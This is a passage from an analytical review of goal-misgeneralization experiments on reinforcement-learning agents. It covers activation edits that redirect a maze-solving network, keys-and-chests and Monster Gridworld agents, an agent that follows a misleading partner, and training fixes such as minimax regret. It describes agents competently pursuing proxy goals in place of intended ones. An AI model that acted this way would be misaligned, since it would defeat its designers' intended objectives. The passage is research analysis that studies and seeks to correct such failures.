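The team measured how well this worked using the path score P from their earlier analysis, which is the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct route to a square. A mouse that always makes the right move scores 1, and one that chooses each of its five actions with equal probability scores 0.2. They removed the cheese from each maze, targeted each open square in turn, and averaged the scores. In 13 by 13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average of 0.647. Editing all eleven channels, with a smaller value of +1.0 in each, gave 0.695.

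P is an average per move, so these scores make the control seem tighter than it was. With a score of 0.647, the probability that the mouse would go straight to a target ten steps away is only 0.647¹⁰, or about 1.3%. With a score of 0.695, it would be about 2.6%. The mouse would reach the target more often than that, because it can pause or step back and still get there, but the edit doesn't give the experimenters full control.

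The scores behind these averages also varied widely between squares. Mini and colleagues measured how far each target was from the usual route between the starting square and the top-right corner. For targets on the route, the score was about 0.9, but the mouse tends to go that way without any edit. For targets 25 steps off the route, it was below 0.3, and for the most distant ones it was about 0.2, the same as for random moves. Still, the edited network scored higher than the unedited one at every distance, by a factor of up to about five.

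Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other ways of tracking cheese they had not found. The edit may also be a poor imitation of cheese, because real cheese produces moderate values in many channels, while the edit produces one very large value unlike anything in the network's training.

### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

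The team's other method edits the whole layer at once. They run the network on two pictures that differ in one respect, subtract one set of activations from the other, and add or subtract the difference later. If h stands for the layer's activations and v for the difference, the edited activations are

h′ = h + α × v,

where α = 1 adds the vector and α = −1 subtracts it.

For the *cheese vector*, the two pictures show the same maze with the mouse on its starting square, but only one includes the cheese. Turner explains the arithmetic with an imaginary layer with only two activations. If they are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the cheese vector is (1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1). If the activations are (0, 0) when the mouse has moved to another square, subtracting the vector gives (−1, −1), and the network finishes its calculation using those values.

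On the starting square, subtracting the cheese vector restores the activations of a maze without cheese. On other squares it may not, because the activations also depend on where the mouse is, but the subtraction still worked throughout most mazes. Across 100 mazes, it lowered the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03, and the mouse usually went to the top right instead. Adding random numbers of similar size to the activations made the mouse's moves incoherent, so subtracting the cheese vector did more than disrupt the network.

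Turner computed the *top-right vector* by comparing an ordinary maze with a copy in which he had opened a path to the extreme top-right square. Adding this vector drew the mouse to the top-right corner, even in mazes where it normally stopped some way below it. Each of the two vectors worked either when added or when subtracted, but not both.

| | Add it | Subtract it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese vector | Almost no effect | Mouse mostly ignores the cheese |
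| Top-right vector | Mouse is drawn more strongly to the corner | Almost no effect |

If the vectors turned a desire up or down, adding and subtracting them should both have worked. Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, suggested that the cheese vector instead affects whether the network detects cheese at a particular place. On this account, subtracting the vector hides the cheese from the network, but adding it does nothing because the network already detects the cheese. This explanation also predicts that a cheese vector from one maze should work in another only if the cheese is in about the same place, and the team found that it worked only when the two locations were within about two squares of each other. In several mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect on the mouse's moves as removing the cheese from the picture, though in a few it did not.

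The structure of the network makes this less surprising. Its image-processing layers pass information only between neighbouring positions, so by the middle of the network, a pixel in the centre of the picture can affect only 100 of the 256 positions in a channel. The cheese affects the activations locally, probably in a similar way wherever the mouse is, and subtracting the cheese vector removes most of that effect.

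A similar explanation might work for the top-right vector. It might represent an open path to the extreme corner, which most mazes don't have, so in those mazes there would be nothing to subtract. Mini and colleagues instead suggest that the network represents how high a priority the corner is and that adding the vector raises this priority. If so, subtracting the vector should have lowered the priority, and Turner says he doesn't know why it didn't.

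The network trained with cheese in a 6 by 6 region was an exception, because adding the cheese vector did increase cheese-seeking in the maze he tried. Subtracting the vector reduced cheese-seeking in all the networks that ever went out of their way for cheese, including one trained on a 15 by 15 region, although the results were ambiguous for the 2 by 2 network, which rarely did so.

The top-right vector transferred between mazes more easily than the cheese vector, but it didn't always send the mouse to the top-right corner. In one maze, a transferred vector seemed to make the mouse go up and then right without quite reaching the corner. A vector from a small maze sent the mouse to the middle of a larger one. When Turner scaled the vector up far enough, the network's choices stopped making sense. At normal strength, he could add the top-right vector and subtract the cheese vector at the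 same time and get both effects.

### A general route-finder with a favourite route

These edits are the best evidence from the game agents so far that capabilities and goals are separable. The turns that lead to a targeted square differ from maze to maze, so the edit can't be triggering a fixed series of moves. Training never rewarded the mouse for reaching most of these squares. Some part of the network can produce the moves that lead to many different locations when given one as a target.

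Trim and Grayston found a small example of the same flexibility without editing anything. In a maze with no cheese, their network gave moving up a probability of more than 80%. To test whether this was simply a habit of going up, they tried a maze in which the mouse could go up or left, and going left brought it closer to the top-right corner along the corridors. The network chose left with a probability of 96%.

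However, the mouse is easiest to redirect along the route it practised in training, and redirection works less well farther from that route. A fully general route-finder would work equally well across the maze. The context-bound reading predicts the uneven results, because on that reading the skill consists largely of responses to situations the mouse met on its way to the top right.

The way the mouse fails complicates that argument. When Mini and colleagues swapped in channels from mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse didn't wander or get stuck, but usually went to the top-right corner instead. The distant target may have been less attractive than the top-right corner.

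An experimenter could check this by removing the pull of the corner and then trying the distant targets again. Subtracting the top-right vector has almost no effect, so it wouldn't work for this test. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* comes closest to such a test. In 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares with cheese in the bottom-right corner, it changed the values of the late channel that pushes the mouse to go up. The share of mazes in which the mouse reached the cheese rose from 40% to 52%. So in at least some of the mazes where the mouse normally fails, the rest of the network could find the way once the upward push was changed. The mouse still failed in almost half of the 1,000 mazes, and the experiment doesn't show whether the pull of the corner or a lack of skill was to blame.

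### Did the goal change, or only the location of the cheese?

A commenter on the team's first write-up questioned whether the edits to channel 55 had anything to do with goals. The channel seems to record where the cheese is. If an experimenter changes that record and the mouse goes to the wrong place, the natural description is that the mouse still wants cheese but has a false belief about the cheese's location.

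Grietzer replied that several of the channels register the location of the cheese, but each seems to make the mouse more likely to pursue it under slightly different conditions, so they don't all work like entries in one shared record. On this view, each channel is an input to its own cheese-seeking process. The evidence was preliminary: editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, but the effect of channel 42 seemed to be limited to certain parts of the maze.

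The team also replied that they used "cheese-seeking motivation" as shorthand for the part of the network's calculation that draws the mouse towards a place, normally wherever the cheese is. Changing that place therefore changes part of the motivation. Any motivation must eventually consist of simple operations that don't look like motivations, so it shouldn't be surprising that one of them looks like a record of a location.

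That is a fair point about wording, but the difficulty remains. If someone moves the real cheese and the mouse follows it, nobody says the mouse's goal has changed. The edit does much the same thing from inside the network, and less effectively. The commenter also argued that changing beliefs would be a poor way to control a more capable agent. To make such an agent put red balls in a blue basket, an experimenter would have to find false beliefs that happened to lead to that behaviour. The team agreed, and said they were more interested in how training produces motivations than in controlling agents this way.

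The objection limits what the edits show about separability, but they are still relevant. Suppose the toy Agent A has the goal "reach the coin" and a map that shows the coin by the wall. Someone could send A to the ledge by writing "reach the ledge" into its goal slot or by moving the coin to the ledge on its map. Either change would work only if A's route-finder could handle a new destination, so the maze edits support the claim that the mouse's navigation works for different destinations. But only the first change would show that A has a replaceable goal, and the edits to channel 55 look more like the second. They don't show whether anyone could make the mouse use its navigation for something unlike fetching cheese, such as staying as far from the cheese as possible.

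The objection seems to apply less to the top-right vector, since there is no object in the corner for the mouse to have a false belief about. But Turner made the vector from two mazes with different walls, so it might make the mouse act as though there were an open path to the corner.

### Editing agents with several targets

An agent that has learned to pursue several objects allows a better test, because an experimenter can leave them all in view and try to change which one it goes for. The master's thesis behind *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* ran this test in Heist, a Procgen game in which the agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order before it can reach a gem. The test maze had one of these objects in each of its four arms and no locks, so the agent could go straight to any of them. It took the blue key first 93% of the time.

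The edit added the same number to every activation in a layer. When the researchers added 4.8 in the last image-processing layer, the agent went for the green key 94% of the time and still found its way through the maze. Subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key, but only 52% of the time. Edits to that layer made it go for the gem only about 3% of the time, but an edit to the first layer raised that rate to 50%.

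These results show that the agent can use the same navigation to reach several targets, but it had practised reaching all four in training, because it needed the keys to get to the gem. The experimenters also had no way of knowing in advance which number would lead to which object, so they could not simply enter the target they wanted.

The belief objection applies here too. In a normal game, activations are strongly negative at first and rise as the agent collects objects. The thesis proposes that adding a positive number imitates a later stage of the game. If so, the agent might go for the green key because its network is in the state that normally follows collecting the blue one. The edit would then make the agent's record of progress wrong without changing its aim of collecting everything in order.

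In another experiment, the researchers set activations to zero in the regions around three of the four arms. The agent went to the remaining arm every time, and it kept avoiding the edited arms when the researchers shuffled the objects. Zero is within the normal range for these activations, so the result is less likely to come from putting the network in an abnormal state. It suggests that the network marks *places* worth visiting, and that the rest of its navigation uses whichever place is marked.

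The thesis also interprets the agent's layers as a goal-identification stage followed by a navigation stage. Simple classifiers trained on one of the middle layers could identify the agent's current target with 99.3% accuracy, but this fell to 76.8% in a later layer. Accuracy for the direction of the agent's next move was highest in that later layer, but it rose only from 63.6% to 67.3%, so much of the information about where to move was already present in the middle layer.

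### Robots and a box-pushing planner

Researchers have also begun to edit the activations of robot controllers, and how strongly a success would support separability depends on the design of the edit. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) uses the rewards that followed a controller's actions to build one reusable vector for steering controllers that have no built-in goal input. If a fixed vector like this redirects a robot, the skill must come from the original network. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) instead trains a second, smaller policy to choose new edits at every step, based on the robot's state and surroundings. That may be more useful in practice, but it is weaker evidence of separability because the second policy can supply some of the skill.

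*Editing the Goal* (2026) concerns a robot policy that follows written instructions. The researchers change how the network represents the word for the goal without changing the instruction itself, then compare the effect with that of random edits. Because the designers gave this policy a separate input for its goal, redirecting it would be weak evidence about whether training creates such a separation in networks that weren't designed with one.

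A network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban comes closer to Agent A than any of these. The player pushes boxes onto target squares and can't pull them back, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. Training rewarded the network for playing well but didn't give it a planning procedure. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that it learned to plan. Some of its channels mostly record where the targets are. Others, called path channels, record the direction in which the network plans to push a box from each square. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, one square at a time, and removes the last few steps of any path that runs into an obstacle.

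The researchers checked this by editing the path channels for boxes. In 86.3% of 10,000 tests, the edits made the network take a different action that they had chosen. The planning machinery could also work well beyond its training conditions. The network was trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but it solved a 40 by 40 level when the researchers multiplied the settings that extend its paths by 1.4.

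The maze network is poorly suited to this kind of search because it has no memory and processes each picture once. The Sokoban network keeps information from one move to the next and runs through its layers three times before each move. How far a network separates its targets from its route-finding may therefore depend on its architecture as well as its training. However, Taufeeque and colleagues' edits changed the Sokoban network's plans, not its targets. A closer equivalent of the cheese experiment would write a false target into the channels that record target locations and test whether the network plans a route for a box to an empty square.

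## Agents that keep pursuing a means: keys, shields and partners

The wall in CoinRun and the corner of the maze were only places where the reward happened to be. In three other experiments, the agent wrongly pursued something it had needed to get the reward: keys that open chests, shields that stop monsters, and a partner that knows the way. Obtaining the means is part of being good at a task, so in these cases it is harder to distinguish the agent's skill from its goal.

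### Keys that open nothing

Matthew Barnett suggested the game with keys and chests in 2019. Langosco and colleagues built it by adapting Heist, the Procgen game with coloured keys and a gem. The agent moves through a maze and adds keys to its inventory by touching them. Touching a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

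Each key opens one chest. In a training maze with, say, 4 keys and 8 chests, the agent can use every key, but in a test maze with 8 keys and 4 chests, it can use only four. Training never gave it a reason to distinguish "collect every key" from "collect the keys you need", because the agent needed every key in the training mazes.

In the test, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the run trying to collect the pictures of keys in the top right corner of the screen, where the game displays the inventory.

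These two mistakes reduce the agent's reward by very different amounts. If the discount is 0.999 per step, as in CoinRun, a detour of 50 steps to fetch a useless key lowers the value of the last chest by only about 5%. An agent that chases the inventory pictures loses the reward from every chest that is still closed. Langosco and colleagues report a much lower average reward in the test mazes than in the training mazes, but that doesn't show how much each mistake contributed. Some of the drop could also come from the mazes, if the test mazes allowed fewer openings than the training ones.

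jbkjr and Langosco describe the agent's behavioural objective as collecting as many keys as possible, "while sometimes visiting chests". The qualification is important because opening a chest uses up a key. An agent that wanted to hold as many keys as possible would stay away from chests, and this agent doesn't. A commenter, adamShimi, suggested a different description, "collect all the keys and then open all the chests", and asked whether the agent does this when the inventory doesn't distract it. If so, the agent does everything its designers wanted, slightly late, and it would be an exaggeration to say that it has the wrong goal. A count of the chests it leaves closed in those runs would decide between the two descriptions.

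Langosco and colleagues classify the keys as an instrumental goal, meaning something useful only for getting something else. But an agent that valued keys only for opening chests would stop collecting them once it had enough, and it would ignore pictures of keys it already holds. The network has no memory, so it can't learn from one failed attempt to reach the pictures before the next, but all the information it needs is on the screen.

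Chasing the pictures would ordinarily count as a failure of skill, because the agent treats part of the display as part of the maze, but it is also the clearest expression of the supposed goal. The goal of collecting keys therefore seems to be a single trained response to the sight of a key, which looks like skill when keys are scarce and like a wrong goal when they are plentiful. The agent's ability to get through the maze could still be separate. The edits to the Heist agent redirected it between keys and a gem without destroying its navigation, and a network trained on an adapted version of the same game might have a similar structure.

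### Shields without monsters

In Monster Gridworld, a game by Shah and colleagues, the agent starts on a 14 by 14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for collecting an apple and loses 1 point when a monster catches it, unless it has a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. Collecting a shield earns no points. The agent observes the whole grid and how many shields it has, up to a maximum of ten. The best strategy is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone.

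The team trained agents on runs of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on runs of 200 steps. Trained agents often destroy all the monsters, but rarely within the first 25 steps, so the agents trained on 25 steps had almost no experience of a grid without monsters. In the test, these agents collected more shields and fewer apples than the agents trained on 200 steps. The agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost identically to those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, both groups collected shields only about as often as an agent moving at random, which suggests that they were just picking up shields that happened to be in their way.

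The team trained ten networks for each length of training run and discarded the best and the worst. The results come from 100 test runs of each of the remaining eight. Every network trained for at least 3 billion steps, so the agents trained on short runs had plenty of practice, but in a narrower range of situations.

Shah and colleagues report that the agent trained on short runs "doesn't switch completely" to apples. They describe a range of goals that fit the short training runs, from preferring shields only when there are monsters to preferring them always, and place the agent somewhere in the middle. Its behaviour could come from a separate goal that is a weighted mixture of these preferences, or from a habit of approaching shields that weakens, but doesn't vanish, when there are no monsters in view.

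Another possible explanation is that the agent has the correct goal. An agent that wants apples and wants to avoid monsters should keep collecting shields if it expects more monsters, and the agent trained on short runs had little opportunity to learn that an empty grid stays safe. Langosco and colleagues roughly equate capability with understanding how the environment works, and on that view this agent has a gap in its capability. An experimenter could test this explanation by waiting until the agent has ten shields, when another would give it no extra protection. An agent that was only being cautious should then turn to the apples.

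Shah and colleagues list collecting shields among the agent's capabilities, and collecting apples and shields as its misgeneralized goal. The agent could almost certainly have done what its designers wanted, since it already collects some apples, and walking to an apple requires the same moves as walking to a shield. It went wrong in choosing between apples and shields. Monster Gridworld is therefore a better example than the game with keys of an agent keeping its skill but having the wrong priorities, although crossing an open grid takes only modest skill.

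In *All of Maximilian Kaufmann's Comments + Replies*, Kaufmann asked how much "coaxing" the examples had taken, and Rohin Shah answered from memory. The team knew from the beginning which mechanism they wanted to show in Monster Gridworld, but they had to adjust the game quite a bit to get this result. In one version, the agents ran away from the monsters instead of collecting shields, so the team made the monsters faster. In another, the agents never learned to plan their routes and seemed to wander. The published agents are skilful partly because the team kept changing the game until they were, so their skill is weak evidence of how often skill outlasts the intended goal in games that nobody has adjusted.

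### A partner that leads the wrong way

The team found the third case in an agent that other researchers at DeepMind had built for a different purpose. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent intended to learn by watching others. The agent moves through a simulated landscape with obstacles and large coloured spheres, and has to visit the spheres in a particular order or its reverse. The order changes from game to game, and nothing in the landscape reveals it. The agent earns 1 point for the first sphere and 1 for each correct sphere after that, and loses 1 for each wrong sphere. After a mistake, it continues as though the sphere it has just entered were its first.

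In training, the agent often had a partner, a scripted bot that knew the order. The partner could vanish partway through a run, so the agent had to remember what it had seen. The agent got no reward for following the partner, but the researchers added a second training signal that pushed the network to keep track of where the partner was. Agents trained without this signal couldn't solve even part of the task.

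The misleading partner in Shah and colleagues' test, which they call an "anti-expert", always goes to a wrong sphere next. Because the agent was good at following it, the agent scored far worse than a policy that acts at random. An agent that follows the anti-expert perfectly gains 1 point at the first sphere and loses 1 at every sphere after it, so its score after ten spheres is −8. Doing nothing or acting at random would usually score 0 or 1.

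The agent receives its most recent reward as an input and has a memory, so it could in principle notice the penalties and stop. With the five spheres that Shah and colleagues used, a reasoner who knew the rules would need very few penalties to work out the correct order. Suppose that order is A, B, C, D, E and back to A, and the partner goes from A to C to E to B. The three penalties show that A and C, C and E, and E and B are not neighbours. C's neighbours must then be B and D, and E's must be A and D, which leaves A and B as the last neighbouring pair. An agent that reasoned this way would lose three points before it could start earning rewards.

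However, an agent that doesn't use the penalties can't tell an anti-expert on this route from an expert, because A, C, E, B, D would be the correct order in some other game. A policy that ignores its rewards will follow either of them along the route equally competently, just as a policy that ignores coins plays equally well wherever the coin is.

During training, the agent had met only near-perfect experts, as Bhoopchand and colleagues note, so it had little reason to connect penalties with abandoning its partner. They also found a unit in the network's memory that becomes active whenever the agent is inside a sphere, whether the sphere earns a reward or a penalty. Other units may register the difference, so this is only a hint about how the network treats its rewards.

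### The same agent with its view flipped

This agent got stuck near the top of the map when its view was flipped vertically, which Shah and colleagues present as a contrasting case of capability failure. The result also shows how much the claim that the agent "kept its capabilities" depends on the choice of test.

The agent senses the world through a 14 by 14 grid of rays rather than a picture, and each ray gives the type and distance of the object it hits. If the flip swapped the upward-pointing rays with the downward-pointing ones, the compass direction of every sphere and obstacle was still correct. The landscape, physics and rules were also unchanged. The agent still received all the information it needed, in a different arrangement, but it could no longer get around.

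This counts against treating "navigating around obstacles" as an ability the agent carries from one situation to any other. Its competence depends on its observations having the same form as in training, which the anti-expert did not change. But this doesn't prove that the agent lacks a general ability to find its way, since the toy Agent A, which plans on a map, would also get stuck if its map were garbled.

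Bhoopchand and colleagues tested the skill in many other ways, and the agent still showed it in most of them. The agent could follow recordings of a human player, although it had trained only with bots. It could also follow a partner that moved erratically half the time, a kind of partner it had never met in training. When both the terrain and the obstacles were harder than anything in training, the agent still followed almost perfectly but could no longer remember the route after the partner left. So following and remembering are at least partly separate skills.

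Training had varied the size of the world, the terrain, the obstacles and the partner's speed, but never which way up the view was. This fits the CoinRun results on changes of appearance. The erratic partner is an exception because the agent tolerated a kind of variation that training hadn't included, which a simple list of practised responses would not obviously predict.

### Could the agent have visited the spheres correctly?

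Shah and colleagues' definition requires the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, at least after quick tuning. For this case, they list navigation and imitation as capabilities, but not the one the test required, which was working out the order without a reliable guide.

There is direct evidence that the agent lacked this ability. Bhoopchand and colleagues report that it can't solve the task when it has no partner at all. They had also arranged its training in a way that kept it dependent. To measure dependence, they compared the agent's scores under three conditions:

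CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo) / E

E is the expert's score. A_full, A_half and A_solo are the agent's scores when the expert is present for the whole run, for the first half, or not at all. An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing has A_full = E, A_half = E/2 and A_solo = 0, which gives CT = 0.75. CT is 1 for an agent that also remembers the whole route, and 0 for one that does equally well without the expert.

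In a small, flat world with four spheres, an earlier agent learned first to follow, then to remember, and finally to experiment, trying out spheres until it had found the order for itself. CT rose to nearly 1 and then fell back towards 0 as the agent's scores kept improving. The researchers wanted to study how agents learn from others, so they prevented their main agent from reaching the last stage. Training made the worlds harder whenever CT rose above 0.85 and easier whenever it fell below 0.75, so following always remained a better strategy than exploring alone. Shah and colleagues tested this main agent.

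Quick tuning might have restored the missing ability. The earlier agent learned to experiment once it could follow and remember, and the main agent can do both. The definition also requires only that tuning be quick compared with learning from scratch. That is easy to meet here, because agents trained without a partner learned to avoid the spheres altogether. Bhoopchand and colleagues mention further training towards independence as future work, but Shah and colleagues did not report trying it. An agent that meets an anti-expert at the start of a run could plausibly have pursued the intended goal, but this is unproven.

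The original study contains better evidence, in four runs that its researchers used to illustrate how the agent copies:

| What the partner does | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Stays away for the whole run | Fails to solve the task |
| Shows the correct route, then vanishes halfway through | Continues on the correct route alone |
| Shows the correct route, then switches to a wrong one halfway through | Follows the partner onto the wrong route |
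| Shows a wrong route, then vanishes halfway through | Continues on the wrong route alone |

In the run where the partner switches routes, the agent has already spent 900 steps on the correct route. If the partner had vanished then, the agent would presumably have continued correctly, as it did in the run where the partner vanished. It could do the intended task without tuning, but it followed the partner into penalties. This case fits the definition much better than an anti-expert that misleads the agent from the start. The evidence would be stronger with more than one run of each kind.

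Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, say that the agent competently pursues the goal "follow the red agent". This description is too narrow, because in the run where a misleading partner vanishes, the agent keeps making the same mistakes with no red agent to follow. "Repeat what the partner did" fits better. But that is also a good description of the skill that Bhoopchand and colleagues set out to create, so they treat as a capability the same behaviour that Shah, Krakovna and colleagues treat as a misgeneralized goal. Bhoopchand and colleagues recorded success when the agent went round the spheres in the same direction as its partner, and it did so in every completed circuit of 1,000 trials.

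Bhoopchand and colleagues also say they can't tell whether the agent remembers a path through the landscape or the order of the spheres. They suggest moving the spheres at the moment the partner vanishes. The agent would be replaying a route if it went to the old locations, but if it visited the spheres in the same order at their new locations, it would have a stored list of targets and a way of reaching them wherever they were. That would be a separation between a target and the skill of getting there, although the agent would still have the habit of copying the list from a partner.

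### Are these just capability failures?

In an online discussion of Shah and colleagues' examples, one commenter objected that they look like failures of capability, not alignment. The commenter argued that an agent is bound to fail if its environment suddenly changes and it cannot learn from the change, and saw no reason to conclude from this that AI systems will rebel or deceive people.

Shah and colleagues' definition already includes the principle, so the disagreement is about individual cases. The objection is weakest for Monster Gridworld, where the agent clearly can collect apples. It is correct when the key collector chases pictures in its inventory, but not when the agent only fetches too many keys, because it can still open chests. The objection is somewhat plausible for an agent that meets an anti-expert at the start of a run, and much less so for one that has just completed the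 correct route.

The commenter's point about learning also needs qualifying in the last of these cases. The agent's settings are fixed during the test, but its memory lets it learn a new order in every run, from its partner's movements rather than its penalties. This could be called a limited ability to learn or a misplaced loyalty to the partner. The choice is partly one of wording, but "loyalty" probably implies more than a network with this training history contains.

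A second commenter drew the milder conclusion that a system in strange circumstances can go wrong while staying surprisingly competent, but that this isn't what usually happens. One of the paper's authors agreed about the systems of the time, which were not very general or competent, but expected the conclusion to stop holding as systems became more so. That forecast doesn't make the game agents evidence that skill normally outlasts the intended goal, and the author didn't claim that it does.

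A failure of capability can also be relabelled as a wrong goal. In a separate discussion of the same distinction, a participant gave the example of a robot that plans by searching through possible actions and does badly in a new place because the search is too hard for it. This looks like a lack of capability, but someone could infer from the robot's behaviour a reward that it maximizes and say that it had the wrong goal. The participant thought that this would be going too far. Another comment in that discussion suggested telling the two kinds of failure apart by experiment, such as by training the system a little more.

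For the agent that follows its partner, the experiment would be to train it briefly with some partners that mislead it, test it with new partners, and compare it with an untrained network given the same training. If the agent soon learned to leave a partner that made it lose points and find the order for itself, it would be fair to say that it had been capable of the task but had pursued something else. If it needed almost as long as the untrained network, the first commenter would be right about this case.

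## Changing the goal by changing the training

If an agent's skill and goal are separate, researchers should be able to correct the goal with little effort and without changing the skill. The obvious way is to vary the training so that the proxy stops predicting the reward. In CoinRun, a small change removes most of the misgeneralization, but the maze requires a much larger one.

### Moving the coin in 2% of levels

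Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was randomly placed, and tested them all on levels where it was always randomly placed. The 2021 version, by Koch and colleagues, used shares of 0%, 2%, 3%, 6% and 11%, and the later paper's chart goes up to 20%. Both papers give the failure rates only in a chart. In a comment under jbkjr and Langosco's post, adamShimi read the 2021 chart as showing that random coins in 2% of the training levels cut goal misgeneralization to about a third. The problem became rarer still as the share rose.

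An agent that ignored the coin would have lost very little reward in the 2% condition. The standard agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained still touched the coin on 59% of the levels where it had been moved. At that rate, an agent trained with the coin placed randomly in 2% of levels would miss it in only about 0.02 × 0.41 = 0.8% of training episodes. Losing the reward that rarely was apparently enough to change where the agent usually went.

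The result shows that a little variety in training can determine which target an agent learns, although 2% of 200 million time steps is still about 4 million steps of practice with moved coins. Each agent in the series learned its running, its jumping and its target together, so the experiment doesn't show how easily anyone could change the target of an agent that has already been trained.

### More capability failures?

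adamShimi also noticed that capability failures became more frequent in the 2021 chart as goal misgeneralization became rarer. He suggested that a few random coins might teach the agent that it has to do something more complicated than go right, without giving it enough practice to do that well.

The rise is hard to interpret because the two papers differ on which levels the team used to count capability failures. The later paper describes these failures as rare and doesn't comment on a rise.

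If the team used levels with randomly placed coins, as in the 2021 description, an agent that goes for the coin would often finish before the end of the level and so meet fewer saws and chasms. If its skill were unchanged, it should die less often. A rise in capability failures would then mean that seeking the coin takes the agent into places where it moves less skilfully, or that it gets stuck between the coin and the wall. The team counts running out of time as a capability failure, even if the agent could have reached either target.

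If the team used the training levels, as in the 2022 description, a rise would be more of a problem for the separable reading. Most of those levels still had the coin at the end, so the agent would have become worse at a familiar kind of level because its target changed. But this could also happen if the agent had to learn more in the same 200 million steps. To find out, the team could test the 0% and 11% agents on the same levels, with the coin back at the wall, and count the deaths. If the 11% agent died no more often than the 0% agent, its new target would not have made it worse at ordinary running and jumping.

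### Coins near the end and cheese near the corner

Shah and colleagues put the coin at a random point within one part of every training level, such as the last 20%. In the test, the coin could be anywhere in the level. Agents trained with coins in the last 20% also collected coins elsewhere, and they could still dodge monsters and obstacles.

Langosco and colleagues' series of maze networks is similar. As they enlarged the region where the cheese could be in training, the mouse did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But to their surprise, it kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was "quite large", long after the corner had stopped being a perfect guide to the reward. The mouse trained on a 5 by 5 region still often went to the corner, even though that region covers 20% of the width of the largest mazes (25 squares), the same fraction as Shah and colleagues' coins.

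adamShimi had offered a guess about how the two games might differ. "Always move right" is a much simpler rule than "go to the coin", whereas finding the way to a corner is nearly as complicated as finding the way to cheese. He thought that an agent might need fewer examples to correct its goal when the two rules are closer in complexity. That would make the maze the easier game to correct, and the results point the other way, as he half noticed himself when he remarked on how few examples CoinRun needed.

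The layout of the games is a better explanation. A CoinRun agent that runs right passes close to most coins wherever they are, so it can do well with the rule "run right, and go to a coin when one is near". Coins in the last 20% of the level are enough to teach that rule. The equivalent rule in the maze, "head for the corner, and turn off when cheese is near", fails whenever the cheese is down a distant branch. Mini and colleagues' statistics fit this rule fairly well, since the mouse was more likely to reach cheese that was close to the corner and to the point where the routes split.

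If this is right, the successful CoinRun agents may have a mixture of habits similar to the mouse's, in a game where the mixture happens to work, rather than a more general goal. An experimenter could check by putting the coin to the left of the starting point, just in view, so that the agent had to move away from the rest of the level to reach it. An agent should go left if its goal is to reach the coin, but not if it runs right and collects what it passes.

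When the cheese is always in a small region near the corner, the maze training also penalizes the mouse only lightly for keeping its old habit of going to the corner. The mouse can visit the corner first and then walk back to the cheese. With the usual discount for delay, ten extra steps reduce the value of the cheese by only about 1%.

### Two ways to train a mouse

In both games, the experimenters knew which proxy to separate from the intended objective. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies whether training could find the levels that separate the two by itself. In the paper's terms, a level is *non-distinguishing* if every best way of pursuing the proxy is also a best way of pursuing the intended objective, as in a maze with the cheese in the corner. A level is *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly and still do badly at the intended objective,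 as when the cheese is somewhere else. Goal misgeneralization is a particular danger when distinguishing levels are rare in training and common afterwards.

Standard training maximizes the average reward over a fixed mixture of levels. The alternative uses *regret*, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible result on a level. If V(π; θ) is the expected reward of policy π on level θ, its regret is

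G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

*Minimax expected regret* training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest when an adversary chooses the mixture of levels that makes it largest.

Suppose the best possible reward on every level is 1, and that 1% of training levels and 95% of later levels are distinguishing. One mouse always goes to the cheese and another always goes to the corner.

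| | Average in training | Average afterwards | Regret on the worst mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Goes to the corner | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1 |

Real training never reaches a perfect score. If it can stop at any policy whose average score is within 0.02 of the best, it may stop at the one that sends the mouse to the corner. The study's first theorem shows more generally that when the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the shortfall training tolerates, some policy counts as good enough in training but pursues the proxy afterwards. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to find such a policy.

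The second theorem concerns regret. An adversary facing the corner-seeking mouse would choose only distinguishing levels, where the regret is 1. The best worst-case regret here is 0, so a policy within 0.02 of it can lose at most 0.02 on any mixture of levels, including the later one. The guarantee assumes that the adversary can use every kind of level that will occur later, that the reward is correct on all of them, and that the policy can observe everything relevant about the level. It weakens when part of the level is hidden, as in CoinRun.

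This guarantee doesn't depend on any separation between goals and capabilities. A third mouse might always try to reach the cheese but get lost unless the cheese is in the corner. It would score exactly the same as the corner-seeking mouse, so the adversary would treat it the same way. The method corrects a wrong goal the same way it would correct a missing skill, by making the agent practise where it does worst. Researchers had already promoted this kind of training as a way to make agents' capabilities more robust.

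### What the regret methods achieved

The study tested the idea in three grid games. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the researchers tested whether the mouse goes to the cheese or the dish when they are apart. The third is a version of the game with keys and chests. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%.

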